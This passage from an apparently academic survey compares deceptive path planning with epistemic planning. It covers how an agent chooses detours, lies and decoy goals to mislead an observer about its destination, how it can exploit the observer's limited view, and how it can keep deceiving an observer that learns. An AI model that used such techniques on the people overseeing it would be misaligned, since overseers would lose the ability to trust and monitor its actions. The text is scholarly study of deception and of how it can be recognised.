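On Anna's route, only the four steps up are deceptive by this test. Her next four steps, from (0,4) to (4,4), are truthful because each brings her closer to (6,0). Yet for most of those steps, Ben still thinks the decoy is more likely to be her goal. The test identifies the steps that take Anna away from her goal, but it does not measure how long Ben remains misled.

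Price and colleagues' overall score has a similar limitation. It divides the share of a plan's actions that are deceptive by the share of its cost that is due to deception. For Anna's route, this is 4/14 divided by 8/14, or 0.5. Any detour on a grid with single steps scores 0.5, whether or not it fools Ben, because every step away from the goal requires another to make up for it. In Price and colleagues' ten grid problems, the average scores for their strategies range from 0 to 0.5 in multiples of 0.05, as one would expect if every detour scored 0.5 and every direct plan scored 0.

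There is a strong case that most other route planners work with beliefs. Masters and Sardina define a deceptive path-planning problem to include a model of the observer. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) distinguish between using goal recognition to find an agent's most probable goal and using it to find what an observer most likely believes that goal to be. A deceptive planner needs the second. Price and colleagues also tested their plans on two goal-recognition programs, as well as using the behavioural score.

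In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) study the opposite problem, in which a robot chooses actions that make its goal obvious to people. They argue that this takes second-order theory of mind, because the robot must represent what the observer thinks the robot wants. The same argument applies to a robot that hides its goal. In the two-world model of Anna's trip, Ben's mistake looks first-order because d represents her destination as a plain fact, but it is second-order if we treat her goal as part of her state of mind.

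In route planning the agent only moves, but a planner that uses a model of the observer is planning what that observer will believe. The belief can only be about the agent's goal. In Persiani and Hellström's account, the observer may also be wrong about what the robot can do, but the planner takes that mistake as given and does not try to create it.

The two approaches also treat a tie differently. At (4,4), Ben considers both goals equally likely. Masters and Sardina count this as deceptive. Price and colleagues count an ambiguous action as truthful, because the observer still correctly believes that the real goal is one of the possibilities. Epistemic states support the second view, because Ben has no false belief while he is undecided.

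### What each approach could take from the other

Route planners could use statements to change what the observer expects before the journey starts. In Savas and colleagues' model, the observer starts with a prior probability for each goal, and a lie could raise the decoy's probability. Suppose Anna's lie leaves Ben 95% sure that she is going to the decoy, and he then uses the plain weights to update that probability as he watches her.

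| Steps after Anna starts towards the real goal | Decoy's probability without the lie | Decoy's probability with the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 12% | 72% |
| 2 | 2% | 26% |

The table applies both to the direct route and to the last part of the detour, from (4,4) onwards. In each case, the lie moves the last deceptive point by only one step. A lie about a destination is easy to tell, but it soon loses its effect on an observer who watches closely. The effect would last longer if the lie also explained the route. Cates and Sreedharan's planner chooses lies that change the observer's model of the task so that a detour looks like the best way to the expected goal.

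Route planners could also use the rules for observability. If Ben can see only part of the grid, Anna does not need to make a detour where he cannot see her. If he wrongly thinks she cannot see him, she can use that too.

Epistemic planners, in turn, could use a technique from Price and colleagues based on landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point, such as having the only key to a locked room. One strategy picks the decoy that shares the most landmarks with the real goal, achieves that decoy, and then goes on to the real goal. Another passes through a state that is not too far from either the real goal or the goal nearest the start. The table gives average results for ten package-delivery problems. The last two columns show how much of the plan had passed without each program ranking the real goal first.

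| Plan | Cost | Program without landmarks | Program with landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimal | 13.7 | 44% | 40% |
| in-between state | 16.0 | 69% | 54% |
| decoy with similar landmarks | 22.3 | 90% | 91% |

The decoy strategy misled both programs for most of the plan, but its plan cost was over 60% higher than optimal. Even optimal plans hid the goal part of the time.

Goals about beliefs also have landmarks. In the coin plan, these include the box being open and Ben paying attention. A heuristic that counted landmarks could give credit for the early steps that EFP3.0's count of subgoals misses, without giving credit for pointless ones.

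Epistemic planning could also usefully borrow a measure of partial success from route planning. An epistemic planner treats Anna's goal as either true or false, while a route planner can compare plans by how long they mislead Ben and what resources they use. Benke and colleagues (2021) point out that such measures make deception itself the goal, whereas military deception is a means to some larger aim. Epistemic tasks have the same limitation if they end as soon as Ben believes heads.

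Neither approach deals much with an observer that learns from experience. Cao and colleagues study an observer that watches the same agent make many trips. On each trip, the observer sees the first part of the route and predicts the destination. It then learns the true destination and adjusts its model, while the agent learns what the observer predicted. Existing deceptive planners soon fail because the observer becomes familiar with their routes. An agent that simply reacts to each prediction also falls behind, because it adapts only after the observer has improved.

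Cao and colleagues' planner adapts after every trip too, but after several trips it also changes the strategy it starts adapting from, choosing one that will keep working as the observer learns. In their grid experiments, it kept deceiving the observer after the older methods stopped working. A speaker who lies repeatedly to the same listener faces the same problem, because the listener also learns.

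An observer could also combine the two approaches. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) treats plan recognition as an epistemic planning problem, which existing epistemic planners can solve. An observer with such a system could consider goals that involve his own beliefs. Anna's right turn at (0,4) makes little sense if she wants to reach the decoy, or if she only wants to reach (6,0), but it makes good sense if she wants to reach (6,0) and have Ben expect her at the decoy. If Ben considers that last goal, he can treat the detour meant to mislead him as evidence that she has it.
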